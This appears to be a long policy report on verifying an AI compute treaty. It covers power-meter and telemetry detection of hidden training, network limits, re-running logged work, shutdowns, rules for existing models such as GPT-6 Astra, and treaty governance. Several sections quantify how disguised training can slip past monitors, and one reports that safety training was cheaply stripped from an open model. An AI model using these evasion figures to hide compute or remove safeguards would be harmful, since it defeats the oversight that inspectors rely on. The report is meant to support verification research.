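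The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was serving a model for only about half an hour of that. This was too little time to establish how often a busy chatbot would trigger a false alarm. Kimpson estimates that the rate could be as high as six an hour.

The method also depends on accurate reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record a permitted task, the alarm will sound almost constantly while that task runs, so they will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may classify training as normal and not sound the alarm. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recordings and occasionally run known training to test the alarm. Kimpson warns that these tests should include disguised training, because a faulty monitor may still detect undisguised training.

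Putting a probe on every chip would require millions of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether one meter on a building's power supply might be enough in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their software picks out the rhythm of training in the power readings and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter can be fairly simple, as long as it takes two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

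The best disguise tested hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. But over a full day, the software caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

These results are promising, but nobody has yet confirmed them with measurements from a real data centre. The simulated chatbot traffic in particular follows the researchers' own model. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the rhythm, and data centres may install them for legitimate reasons. Inspectors would then need another meter on the batteries or closer to the chips.

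### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

Because the limits are in FLOP, inspectors also need to know how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that even a perfect power meter gives only a rough answer, because the energy needed for one operation varies. On NVIDIA's older A100 chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. An operator could do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

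Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. The most hidden work the meter could miss, as a share of what the chip could do in that format, is the smaller of these two amounts:

Spare energy = h × (r₁ − r₀)/c + s

Spare time = 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between r₀ and r₁ of energy, and a hidden one uses at least c. The allowance s covers uncertainty about the chip's idle power. Spare time counts double because hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast.

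The measured costs of 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules give an s of about 0.26. The two amounts are equal when h is 0.42. At that point, the meter could miss 1.16 times the most work the chip could do in 16-bit format over the whole period. This is the worst case, and it might be that no real schedule reaches it. In a test, the researchers hid 0.41 times that 16-bit maximum.

Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by re-running the declared work and measuring the energy it uses. That would cut the worst case to 0.34 only if they also knew the chip's clock speed, and they currently have no practical way to check it. Without the clock speed, the worst case would stay near 1. With further assumptions, including about what kind of work an operator would want to hide, the worst case falls to 0.059.

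If that last figure also held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the capacity that inspectors couldn't account for could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two days, but would need 2.7 years for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Power measurements could therefore help enforce a limit near today's largest runs, but not the much lower one in the MIRI draft.

### Limiting and tapping the links between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors would need to be on site but would not need access to code. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would work with minor modifications.

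Suppose each group of chips may send 100 megabits per second. Sending customers 100,000 tokens of text per second would use about three of those megabits. To join a larger training run, the group would have to share a correction for every weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, each set of 16-bit corrections would total 200 gigabytes and take nearly four and a half hours to send, whereas chips in an ordinary run exchange results about once a second.

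But the operator could still train a model within one group. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 23 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months. Groups of 16 would take years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but each would have barely enough memory for a model with a trillion weights. Training methods that exchange results less often would also make it easier to train across groups. Operators would have to rebuild their networks if they later received permission for a large run.

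Network taps would copy the data that passes between chips without slowing the links between them. A trusted device would then check whether the data matched the declared work. The taps could reveal far more than a power meter, because the traffic may contain parts of the model. Each government would need to be confident that the device reported only violations and that the other side had not tampered with it. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

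### Re-running declared work

To account for a data centre's time, the operator would log every job, recording the model, the input, the result and the chips used. It would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each entry so that they could detect any later change to the log. Inspectors would pick entries at random, and a trusted site would rerun those jobs. For a chatbot, the site would check that the declared model gave the logged reply to the same prompt. For training, it would start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy.

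Re-running honestly declared work may not reproduce the original output exactly, because small differences in rounding can change a word and everything after it. Inspectors would need to control these differences or agree on how much variation to allow. Baker and colleagues also list an unsolved problem: how to detect code and data that an operator has designed to pass partial re-runs.

Inspectors would then add up the chip time. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so its log would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a run of that size. If the operator could have spread the run over a year, the log would have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours. Re-running the logged work can show that it was real, but inspectors still need power readings or other evidence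 that the remaining chips were idle.

The trusted site is the main obstacle. It would handle model weights, confidential code and customers' conversations, so a leak there could be worse than the violation the site was meant to detect. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

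### Security features on the chip

NVIDIA's chips already report power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their software separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. It caught at least 99.6% of training disguised across several chips. It did worst against disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked, catching 43% to 87% of the disguised training when it had not seen that type of disguise before.

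The readings don't include weights, training data or prompts, so an operator can share them at little risk. But the operator controls the software that reports them and could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say the system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the chip, signed messages, and protection for the monitoring software.

More advanced security features could record which program and model a chip was running. Many chips can already check their own start-up software or keep data encrypted during a job, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-funded state. They suggest fitting a secure processor beside each chip. This processor could save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test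 one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

Trust in the supplier would still be a problem, because China would have to accept reports from American-designed security hardware and the United States would have to do the same for Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues recommend publishing the designs so that both sides can examine them, and researching how to check whether a finished chip matches its design.

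### A data centre that says it only runs a chatbot

Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s are used only to run a chatbot with 100 billion weights. The operator's log shows 400 million replies a day, each about a thousand tokens long. Generating a day's replies takes 8 × 10²² FLOP. If tests show that the chips run at 20% of their peak speed while serving customers, the replies take up about 47% of the available chip time, and the chips should be idle for the rest.

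Inspectors could compare the declaration with several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Supports the claim | Contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Power use of the building | It rises and falls with customer demand | It has a steady rhythm of about one beat a second |
| Traffic between groups of chips | Mostly text going in and out | Large, regular exchanges among many groups |
| Re-run replies | They match the log | The declared model gives different replies |
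| Chip time | Logged work and idle time add up to the total | Chips are busy with work that isn't in the log |
| Current in a sample of chips | It matches recordings of permitted work | It matches none of them |

If the readings showed that the chips were busy 90% of the time, the log would leave 43% of the site's capacity unexplained. That equals 4,300 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. But the operator might have an innocent explanation, such as testing a new version of the chatbot on thousands of questions. Kimpson and colleagues note that large batches of legitimate work can produce the same repeating pattern as training, and so can a chip's own power controls.

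An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty. Kimpson compares this to nuclear inspections, where inspectors investigate an anomaly before deciding whether anyone has broken the rules. Chip inspectors could ask for the missing log entries, re-run some of the work and examine the chips involved.

Small error rates can produce many false alarms. Software that checked each of a site's 10,000 chips every 30 seconds and wrongly flagged 3% of the checks would raise more than 860,000 false alarms a day. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day. If each took half an hour to investigate, the site would need about 1,700 inspectors working eight-hour shifts. Inspectors should act only when many chips show the same pattern for some time, as they would in a large training run.

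A single meter for the building would raise far fewer alarms, but many of them could still be false. Suppose one data centre in a thousand hides a training run, and a test based on the meter's readings catches 87% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sites. About half of the alarms would then be false, so inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

The cost of investigating a false alarm depends on how many chips are taken out of use. At two dollars per chip-hour, switching off a 10,000-chip site for a day would cost $480,000, while isolating 500 suspicious chips would cost $24,000. Customers might also lose access for a day to a chatbot that runs on the site. A government that made several false accusations would find it harder to get support for a correct one.

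### Why reinforcement learning is hard to classify

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own scored attempts at a task. Generating those attempts is inference and can take most of the computation, so chips used for this training may look as if they are serving a chatbot.

An operator could also put text generation and weight updates in different buildings. Inspectors at the building that generates text might correctly report that its chips only ran a model, even though most of the work for a training run took place there. The same is true of a data centre that generates text for training another model.

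Rahman and Tajdari tested a related case, in which an operator mixed training with inference on the same chips. Their software, which had learned from other disguises, detected 87% to 100% of this mixed training. The test doesn't show how well the software would do if some of the chips never updated any weights.

Inspectors would have a better chance of telling reinforcement learning from ordinary chatbot use if they tracked the model's weights and outputs as well as power use. A chatbot can run for weeks on the same weights, while reinforcement learning repeatedly sends updated weights to the chips that generate text. The operator could give inspectors a fingerprint of its weights and report every change. Under the limit of 100 megabits per second, sending a new set of 16-bit weights for a 100-billion-parameter model would take nearly four and a half hours, which would slow reinforcement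 learning but not prevent it.

Inspectors could also check where a model's answers go. A chatbot sends them to customers, while reinforcement learning sends them to scoring software. To protect customers' privacy, a trusted device could count the answers leaving the site but not store their text. An operator could still save real conversations and train on them later, so operators should have to declare any use of a model's answers for training.

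### Switching chips off

If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the MIRI draft would require the operator to switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stay off. Inspectors can already verify this without learning commercial secrets, by disconnecting the power, sealing the connection and watching the meter. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even if every other check fails, because once the chips are in monitored sites, power to all the chips at each site can be cut from one place.

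Keeping 10,000 H100s off for a year would cost about $175 million in lost use, at two dollars per chip-hour. At the same price, keeping all 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count off would cost nearly $1 billion a day. These figures are rough because rental prices would change if many chips went offline at once. They also leave out the harm to hospitals and businesses that depend on the models running on those chips.

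A government could also abuse the rule by refusing to accept any evidence from a rival's most useful data centre. The treaty should specify in advance what evidence is enough, limit a shutdown to the smallest group of chips in doubt, and set a deadline for reviewing the shutdown. It could let operators move essential services to verified chips before the shutdown begins. An operator that expected long shutdowns would have a strong reason to install meters and slower links before inspectors arrived.

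## Deciding what happens to frontier models that already exist

Inspectors who can tell training from inference also need to know which models the declared chips may run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the MIRI draft's limit for new training, and many people now use them at work. A treaty could leave these models alone, restrict how people use them, or try to take the most dangerous ones out of use. A rule that works for a model whose weights stay on one company's servers may be useless for one whose weights anyone can download.

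### Five possible rules

| Rule | Benefit kept | Risk left | Whether inspectors can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run existing models freely | Every present use, including on private computers | Misuse, and stronger versions made by further training | There is nothing to check |
| Run them, but forbid further training | Nearly every present use, though their knowledge goes out of date | Better tools, and small changes that remove safeguards | Yes for large runs at declared sites, no for small ones |
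| Run them only on monitored chips | Most commercial uses | Copies on undeclared chips | Yes at large sites, rarely for groups of 16 chips or fewer |
| Withdraw those above a capability line | Every use of weaker models | Stolen copies, and dangers that the tests miss | Easily for public services, with difficulty for private use |
| Lock away or delete the weights | Later research if locked away, nothing if deleted | Hidden copies | Only for the copy in storage |

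A treaty can combine these rules, for example by allowing existing models only on monitored chips and limiting further training. Forbidding all further training would be a mistake, because developers use it to repair models. Under a ban, if users found a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, its developer could add filters but couldn't train the fault out of the model. Allowing a small amount of further training would let developers make such repairs, provided they reported them.

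Scher and colleagues note that new ways of prompting could also make an old model more capable. But the MIRI draft provides for testing only models whose training was declared and stayed within its limits. This would exclude the strongest existing models, which all exceeded those limits before the treaty began. Drafters should extend the tests to every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and repeat them as methods improve.

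### What the drafts allow

The MIRI draft would let existing models stay in use, and its commentary gives current versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate service. The book version does the same. Both count any later training of an existing model as post-training and cap it at 10²³ FLOP. Large operators would have to run their models in monitored facilities, but anyone with 16 H100s or fewer could run a model without monitoring.

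Plan A would treat existing models similarly. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world would temporarily stop new training runs, probably by verifying that chips were doing only inference. Buteau adds in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that people could still use existing systems for inference, commercial products and safety work.

Miotti proposed the opposite in 2023, a ban on the possession or use of models above 10²⁴ FLOP by armed forces as well as civilians. His treaty would also require states to prepare and regularly test emergency plans, which could include cutting off API access to a dangerous model. These drills would be useful under any of the drafts, since a government that has never withdrawn a widely used model doesn't know how long doing so would take or which services would fail.

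Leaving existing models in use favours whoever is ahead when the treaty begins. If Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, a freeze would preserve that gap for as long as the treaty lasts. Withdrawing models above a capability limit would narrow the gap, but the United States would lose the most. Negotiators could soften either outcome by giving all parties access to the permitted models on equal terms.

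### Whether existing models are safe enough to keep running

Allowing people to run existing models assumes these models can't cause a catastrophe. Barnett, writing in August 2026, says a treaty could permit inference on them because they are not "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that term broadly, to include any model that can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build another that can, or that someone could modify to do either. He cites no tests showing that existing models fall outside this definition.

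A year earlier, Scher and colleagues had been more tentative, writing that the models of August 2025 didn't "obviously seem capable enough" that using them would substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Both judgements predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

It is unclear whether Astra could directly cause a catastrophe. It reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack, although Irregular never saw it break into a fully hardened target. Whether an attack with Astra became a catastrophe would depend on the target and on how quickly defenders repaired the flaws. Nobody has shown that this could happen, but the case for ruling it out is much weaker than it would have been for the models of 2025.

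The evidence on how well models can do AI research is more reassuring. Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold, and Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers. But a model can help substantially without replacing researchers. Astra fixed 32 of 41 faults that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days, and thousands of copies could do such work at once.

Dangerous modifications are the hardest to rule out. OpenAI's trials show what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools, but not what it could do if a well-funded thief stole its weights and trained it with another 10²³ FLOP. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own.

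His premise is reasonable for most existing models but unproven for the strongest few. A treaty signed now should therefore let people keep using the weaker models and require the parties to test the strongest before deciding whether to allow them.

### What follows if a model is too dangerous to run

If further tests showed that Astra met Barnett's definition, governments could still control it through OpenAI and the data centres that run it, because OpenAI hasn't published the weights. Barnett recommends at least monitoring how the developer of such a model uses it and watching for attempts to copy the weights. He warns that this might not be enough, because someone could have copied the weights before the monitoring began.

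A published model with the same abilities would be much harder to contain. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they could run such a model, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to declare a group of that size. If the model had a trillion weights and the chips ran at 20% of their peak speed, they could generate about 1,600 tokens per second, or nearly 140,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each per day. If each weight were stored in four bits instead of eight, seven chips would be enough.

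To contain this model, governments would have to find and monitor even very small groups of chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A expects 98.5% of existing chips to be tracked down. If the other 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips counted by Epoch AI stayed hidden, there would be about 300,000 hidden chips, enough for nearly 19,000 groups of 16. At declared sites, inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses or check that only approved models were running, and both are harder than detecting a large training run.

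Governments may not have long to prevent this. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by three to 15 months. If the same lag follows Astra's release, people could be downloading an equally capable model sometime between December 2026 and December 2027. A ban on publishing weights above a capability line should therefore come early in any negotiation, because it can't undo earlier publications.

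### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no authority has a complete list of the copies, and anyone who has one can make more. Leaked weights spread in the same way. If a developer has shared a model with only a few organisations, the authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that none of those organisations had made another copy.

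Under Miotti's ban on possession, anyone who had kept a downloaded model above 10²⁴ FLOP would be breaking the law. The police could act when they found a copy, but they couldn't search every private computer, so the ban would mostly affect companies and universities that obey it.

A limit on further training doesn't protect a published model's safeguards either. The same forum post reports that researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, in under an hour on a single chip, for less than $2.50. The model kept its general abilities. An H100 performs only about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, even at its full 16-bit speed. The MIRI draft's reporting duty starts at nearly 3,000 times that.

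Scher and colleagues claim only that a treaty could prevent large modifications. Their cap allows more training on models that use just a few of their weights at a time than on models of the same size that use all of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has nearly 120 billion weights but uses about five billion for each token. Under the rule of six FLOP per active weight per token, 10²³ FLOP would allow training on more than three trillion tokens, far more than a repair needs. Drafters could add a limit on tokens for such models.

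A treaty can still limit how many people use a published model and on what scale. Governments could order the main download sites to remove it and could forbid companies to sell access to it from declared data centres. A person with 16 chips could keep running it, but inspectors could visit a company with 10,000 chips, which could do 625 times as much with it.

Governments have most control before publication. Even Plan A, for all its openness about research, would keep the weights private.

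### What counts as an existing model

Both MIRI texts apply their post-training cap to any AI "created" before the treaty entered into force, but neither defines the term. This hardly matters for a released model, since the public record shows when people began using it. A finished model that its developer had kept private would presumably count too, because the texts refer to creation, not release.

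Neither text requires states to list the models they already have. Operators may have to declare what their chips are running, so inspectors could learn about a private model if someone ran it at a large site. But a government could keep such a model on a disk for years and then present it as an existing model. The treaty should require states to declare every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, whether or not anyone is using it.

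A saved checkpoint from an unfinished run is harder to classify. Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed and plans to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty takes effect on day 88, when the run has reached 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the latest checkpoint counts as an existing model, the developer may use it and train it with up to another 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same chips 42 minutes.

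Finishing the original run would take 2,000 times that allowance, but the developer could try to split the work into 2,000 separate runs unless the treaty capped the total across runs.

The run in progress would have to stop under either text. A state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, with no exception for a run that began legally. The run may resume only with the treaty body's approval.

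The treaty could unintentionally put smaller training runs in violation. A run planned for 5 × 10²³ FLOP is within the limits, but the state must report it before it begins, which is impossible if the run is already under way when the treaty takes effect. A transitional rule could require the developer to pause and report the run within two weeks, without a penalty, and let it continue once inspectors had approved it.

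### The rush to finish before the deadline

If every model finished before the treaty takes effect stays legal, developers will hurry to finish larger ones. A new model normally has competition within months, but the best one finished before the deadline could remain the most capable in the world for decades. A company would therefore have good reason to spend far more on it than usual.

Suppose governments publish the final text a year before it takes effect. In that year, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two and a half times the computation used to train Astra. A developer with 500,000 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 12 times the computation used for Astra. The year's notice would encourage the kind of jump the treaty was meant to prevent, and developers racing the deadline would have less time for safety tests.

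Miotti's draft largely avoids this incentive because nobody could legally use the new model, but it also bans existing models. An earlier cut-off date could reduce the incentive without that ban. The parties could agree that a model above 10²⁴ FLOP counts as existing only if its training had ended by the day they announced the negotiations. Developers would have to put any later model into storage, so they would gain little by hurrying.

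The cut-off date must not be known in advance, or developers would rush to train models before it. It should also not be so early that it outlaws models many customers already depend on. A government whose developers were halfway through a large training run might refuse any date that excluded that run, and the other governments would have to decide whether its membership was worth an exception.

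Developers would need a way to prove when they had finished a model. They could give the other parties a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but an inspector with access to the model can later recalculate it and confirm that the same file existed on the cut-off date. Converting the weights to a smaller number format would also change the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to repeat the conversion from the original file before accepting the new version.

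The treaty could instead list the permitted models. Even if the number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP has grown fivefold since mid-2025, the list would have no more than about 500 entries. Each entry could include the model's developer, fingerprint and permitted uses, and running an unlisted model above the limit would be illegal. Governments would try to add secret models, so the treaty should require both American and Chinese inspectors to test each model before it is added.

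### Scrapped battleships and declared chemical weapons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used this method. It named the ships to be scrapped, as the annotations in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* point out. The parties also gave inventories of their capital ships, the largest warships of the time, and promised to notify each other when they replaced one.

Naming ships avoided later arguments about definitions, but the negotiators still had to decide what to do with ships under construction. The United States proposed scrapping the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished. Japan insisted it was complete and kept it. In return, the United States finished two battleships it had offered to scrap and Britain built two new ones, though all three navies gave up older ships to offset these additions. AI negotiators should expect similar disputes over unfinished training runs, and an exception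 for one country could lead to exceptions for others.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each member declares its stocks, and inspectors verify the quantities and watch the destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in 2023. Declarations can be false, as when inspectors found traces of chemical agents that Syria had not declared. But requiring declarations still makes violations easier to prove, because keeping an undeclared stock violates the convention whatever its owner meant to do with it. A treaty on AI could treat undeclared weights the same way, so that inspectors who found them would not also have to prove that the model was dangerous.

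Neither precedent works for destroying models. A scrapped battleship is gone, and inspectors can measure how many tonnes of a chemical a plant has burned, but deleting one copy of a model leaves all the others. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, with copies of its weights on different hardware, and they save checkpoints during training. A developer that saved one checkpoint a day during a run like Astra's would have about 146. Even tamper-proof training logs might not show that someone had recovered the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, which the developer could do more easily than an outsider.

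Locking a model's weights away is usually better than deleting them. The United States and China could encrypt the weights and each keep half of the key, so that neither could open them alone. Scientists could study the model later if both governments agreed. Inspectors could also use it to identify a stolen copy, by giving the stored model and the suspected copy the same questions and comparing their answers. Deletion would rule out these uses and would not prove that no other copy existed. Deletion makes sense mainly when the parties think that a thief could break into the store.

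### Three models under the five rules

The table applies each rule to a downloadable model, a commercial model behind an interface, and the unreleased checkpoint from the interrupted run.

| Rule | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-6 Astra | Checkpoint at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Nothing changes | Customers keep it, and OpenAI chooses the safeguards | The developer can use it without telling anyone |
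| Cap further training at 10²³ FLOP | Stops large changes at declared sites, but not the removal of safeguards | Allows repairs equal to 0.02% of the original training | Prevents completion, but may allow enough training to make it useful |
| Run only on monitored chips | Unenforceable for private users | Practical, with little change for customers | Reveals its use at declared sites |
| Withdraw if above the capability line | Ends commercial services, but not private use | Ends public access, but inspectors must check OpenAI's own use | Keeps it out of use, but testers must examine it first |
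| Lock away or delete | Has almost no effect on existing copies | Removes the official copy, but can't rule out others | Works if the developer declares every copy |

**gpt-oss-120B** takes up about 60 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on a single H100, so governments could not enforce a monitored-chip rule or a ban against most private users. Its training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate for Astra, and much stronger models are already on sale. The treaty should leave it legal and concentrate on preventing large modifications. If tests later showed it was dangerous, governments could shut down commercial services that offered it but would need other defences against private users.

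**GPT-6 Astra.** A treaty should at least require monitored chips for Astra and a cap on its further training. Under the capability lines in the earlier example, Astra would also have to be withdrawn from general sale because of its cyberattack results. Anyone with an account could confirm that the public service had closed, but inspectors would need to check whether OpenAI was using the model for its own research.

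Customers would need time to move to a weaker model, and 30 days might be enough for most. Hospitals and other essential services could have longer if they used Astra only at monitored sites. The parties could also let approved security teams use Astra to find and repair software flaws. Otherwise, defenders would lose a useful tool while a thief with a copy could keep attacking.

No customer depends on an unreleased checkpoint, and it may be more capable than anything on sale once the developer has post-trained it, so storage is the best choice. At two dollars per chip-hour, the first 88 days of training would have cost about $420 million, which would give the developer a strong reason to hide a copy. Governments could compensate developers that declared every checkpoint by the deadline. A developer that hid one would lose the payment and could never legally run the model.

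## Starting the treaty, changing its limits and ending it

A developer that has to lock a model away will want to know when the ban starts, who can change it and whether it will end. Both MIRI texts have detailed rules on changing the limits and leaving the treaty. Neither has a clause on what brings the treaty into force, although the 120 days for finding and moving chips run from the date it takes effect.

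### Who has to join first

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much longer ASI would take. Still, the two governments could start a treaty by themselves, but they could not keep it going alone for decades.

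They would need the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan to join almost immediately, because the rules on new chips would fail if companies there that supply the chip industry kept selling to anyone. They would also need the countries that own many chips, since even 0.5% of the world's stock is enough to repeat a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a few months.

Nuclear treaties offer two models for the missing clause on when the treaty takes effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, once Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has not taken effect because several of them have not ratified it. An AI treaty should therefore name very few states. The United States, China, the Netherlands and South Korea might be enough, with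 a separate arrangement for Taiwan. Ratification could still be slow, since an American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Developers could use the wait to train larger models unless the treaty had an earlier cut-off date.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to follow the two leading countries, either for security and access to AI chips or under pressure from sanctions. One reader of the draft thought it politically wild for members to regulate countries that had never signed. A drafter replied that an outsider could join and run existing models on its own chips, or stay out and risk losing those chips. The incentive to join is strong for a country with no chip industry but weaker for one that expects the agreement to collapse. Barnett warns that the two leading countries could find it harder to bring others in if fewer states align clearly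 with either of them.

### All at once or in stages

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes adopting its treaty whole. It advises against smaller first steps in a footnote, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The later MIRI draft has the same goal, but its Appendix C describes a way to reach it, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

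| Stage | What states do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First commitments | The US and Chinese leaders renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching inspection methods. | Each government learns what it has and what it could check |
| 2. Regular disclosure | Officials get secure lines. Each side reports yearly, in confidence, on its most consequential AI systems and data centres, and gives notice of large training runs. | Each side can compare the reports with its own intelligence |
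| 3. Negotiated limits | The two countries negotiate the full set of limits and test ways to verify what chips are doing. | Engineers can repair faults in the inspections before anyone relies on them |
| 4. The agreement | The full treaty takes effect and other countries join. | Large training runs stop, under inspection |
| 5. Research | Members work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. | Governments get evidence for deciding whether to go on |
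| 6. Superintelligence | Members apply what they have learned and keep the safeguards. | People get the benefits of ASI, if the research succeeded |

The incident channel that the United States and China are discussing would fit in the second stage. Starting this way requires little of either government and is consistent with past arms control, in which states usually limited what they could already check. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

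But arms control was slow. American and Soviet talks on strategic weapons began in 1969, and the treaty that made both countries phase out thousands of warheads took nine years to negotiate and was signed in 1991. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years. Appendix C sets no dates or test for moving from one stage to the next, so two governments could exchange reports for years while their companies trained larger models.

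A sudden start would need much of the same preparation. In Scher and colleagues' most detailed timetable, monitoring begins on the first day at every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest covered clusters have up to two years, which contradicts the 120 days in the treaty itself. Meeting even the first deadline would require having trained inspectors, cameras and a list of cluster addresses in place before the treaty exists.

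Not every limit has to wait for the fourth stage. As soon as the two countries were giving notice of large runs, they could agree not to exceed the largest one so far, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Small hidden sites would need years to break that limit, so inspectors could begin with the big data centres. This interim cap would stop the largest runs from growing while lawyers worked on the rest, though algorithms could still improve.

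### Who may change the numbers

Any number in the treaty will go out of date, so somebody needs the power to change it. The two MIRI texts give that power to very different bodies.

| | Book version | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Most decisions | Majority vote | Every member must agree |
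| Emergency changes | The head of the technical body can make them at once, for 30 days | The same |
| Keeping an emergency change | The council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then takes a majority vote | Every member must agree |
| Amending the treaty | Every party must accept, or none may object within 90 days of a council recommendation | The council decides alone |
| Other parties | One vote each in a yearly conference that sets policy and the budget | They may suggest amendments and attend some council sessions by invitation |

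If someone published a training method that needed a tenth of the usual computation, the head of the technical body could respond the same day by lowering the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Under the book version, the council would then have 30 days to decide whether to keep the new limit. Ten of its 15 members must be present, and a majority of those voting is enough, so six states could impose the lower limit on the United States and China. Under the MIRI draft, an objection from either country would restore the old limit on day 31. Council members can also veto any decision by the technical body, but it is unclear whether this includes emergency changes in their first 30 days. If it does, either country could restore the old limit sooner.

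The larger council can reach decisions more easily, but a superpower that is outvoted on its most valuable industry can leave the treaty, and one that expects to be outvoted may never join. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because it would have lost its veto over punishments. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty can adapt fastest if few countries have to agree to changes, and that requiring consensus protects it from short-term pressure to relax the limits.

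Their rule guards against limits that are too low as well as limits that are too high. Tightening is usually more urgent, because developers can use a new training method before the council has approved a response to it. Drafters could therefore let an emergency reduction stay in force until both countries agreed to reverse it, but require both to agree before any increase. To prevent abuse, the treaty could limit each reduction to a factor of ten and require a technical review within 30 days. A government that supported a needless reduction would also be restricting its own companies.

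The MIRI draft would let two governments rewrite the obligations of every other member. Those other members would have no vote and could only object or leave, so France or India might reasonably refuse to join. A council of 15 in which every majority had to include both the United States and China would give other countries a real say, though either of those two could still block a change.

### How long a breakout would take

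A state that openly broke the treaty would keep its chips for at least as long as it took others to react. The time it would need for a training run is

t = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed that does useful work. With 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, the chips perform about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would pass the MIRI draft's ban of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours and reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 117 days. Both times are slightly shorter than in earlier examples, which assumed 40% utilisation.

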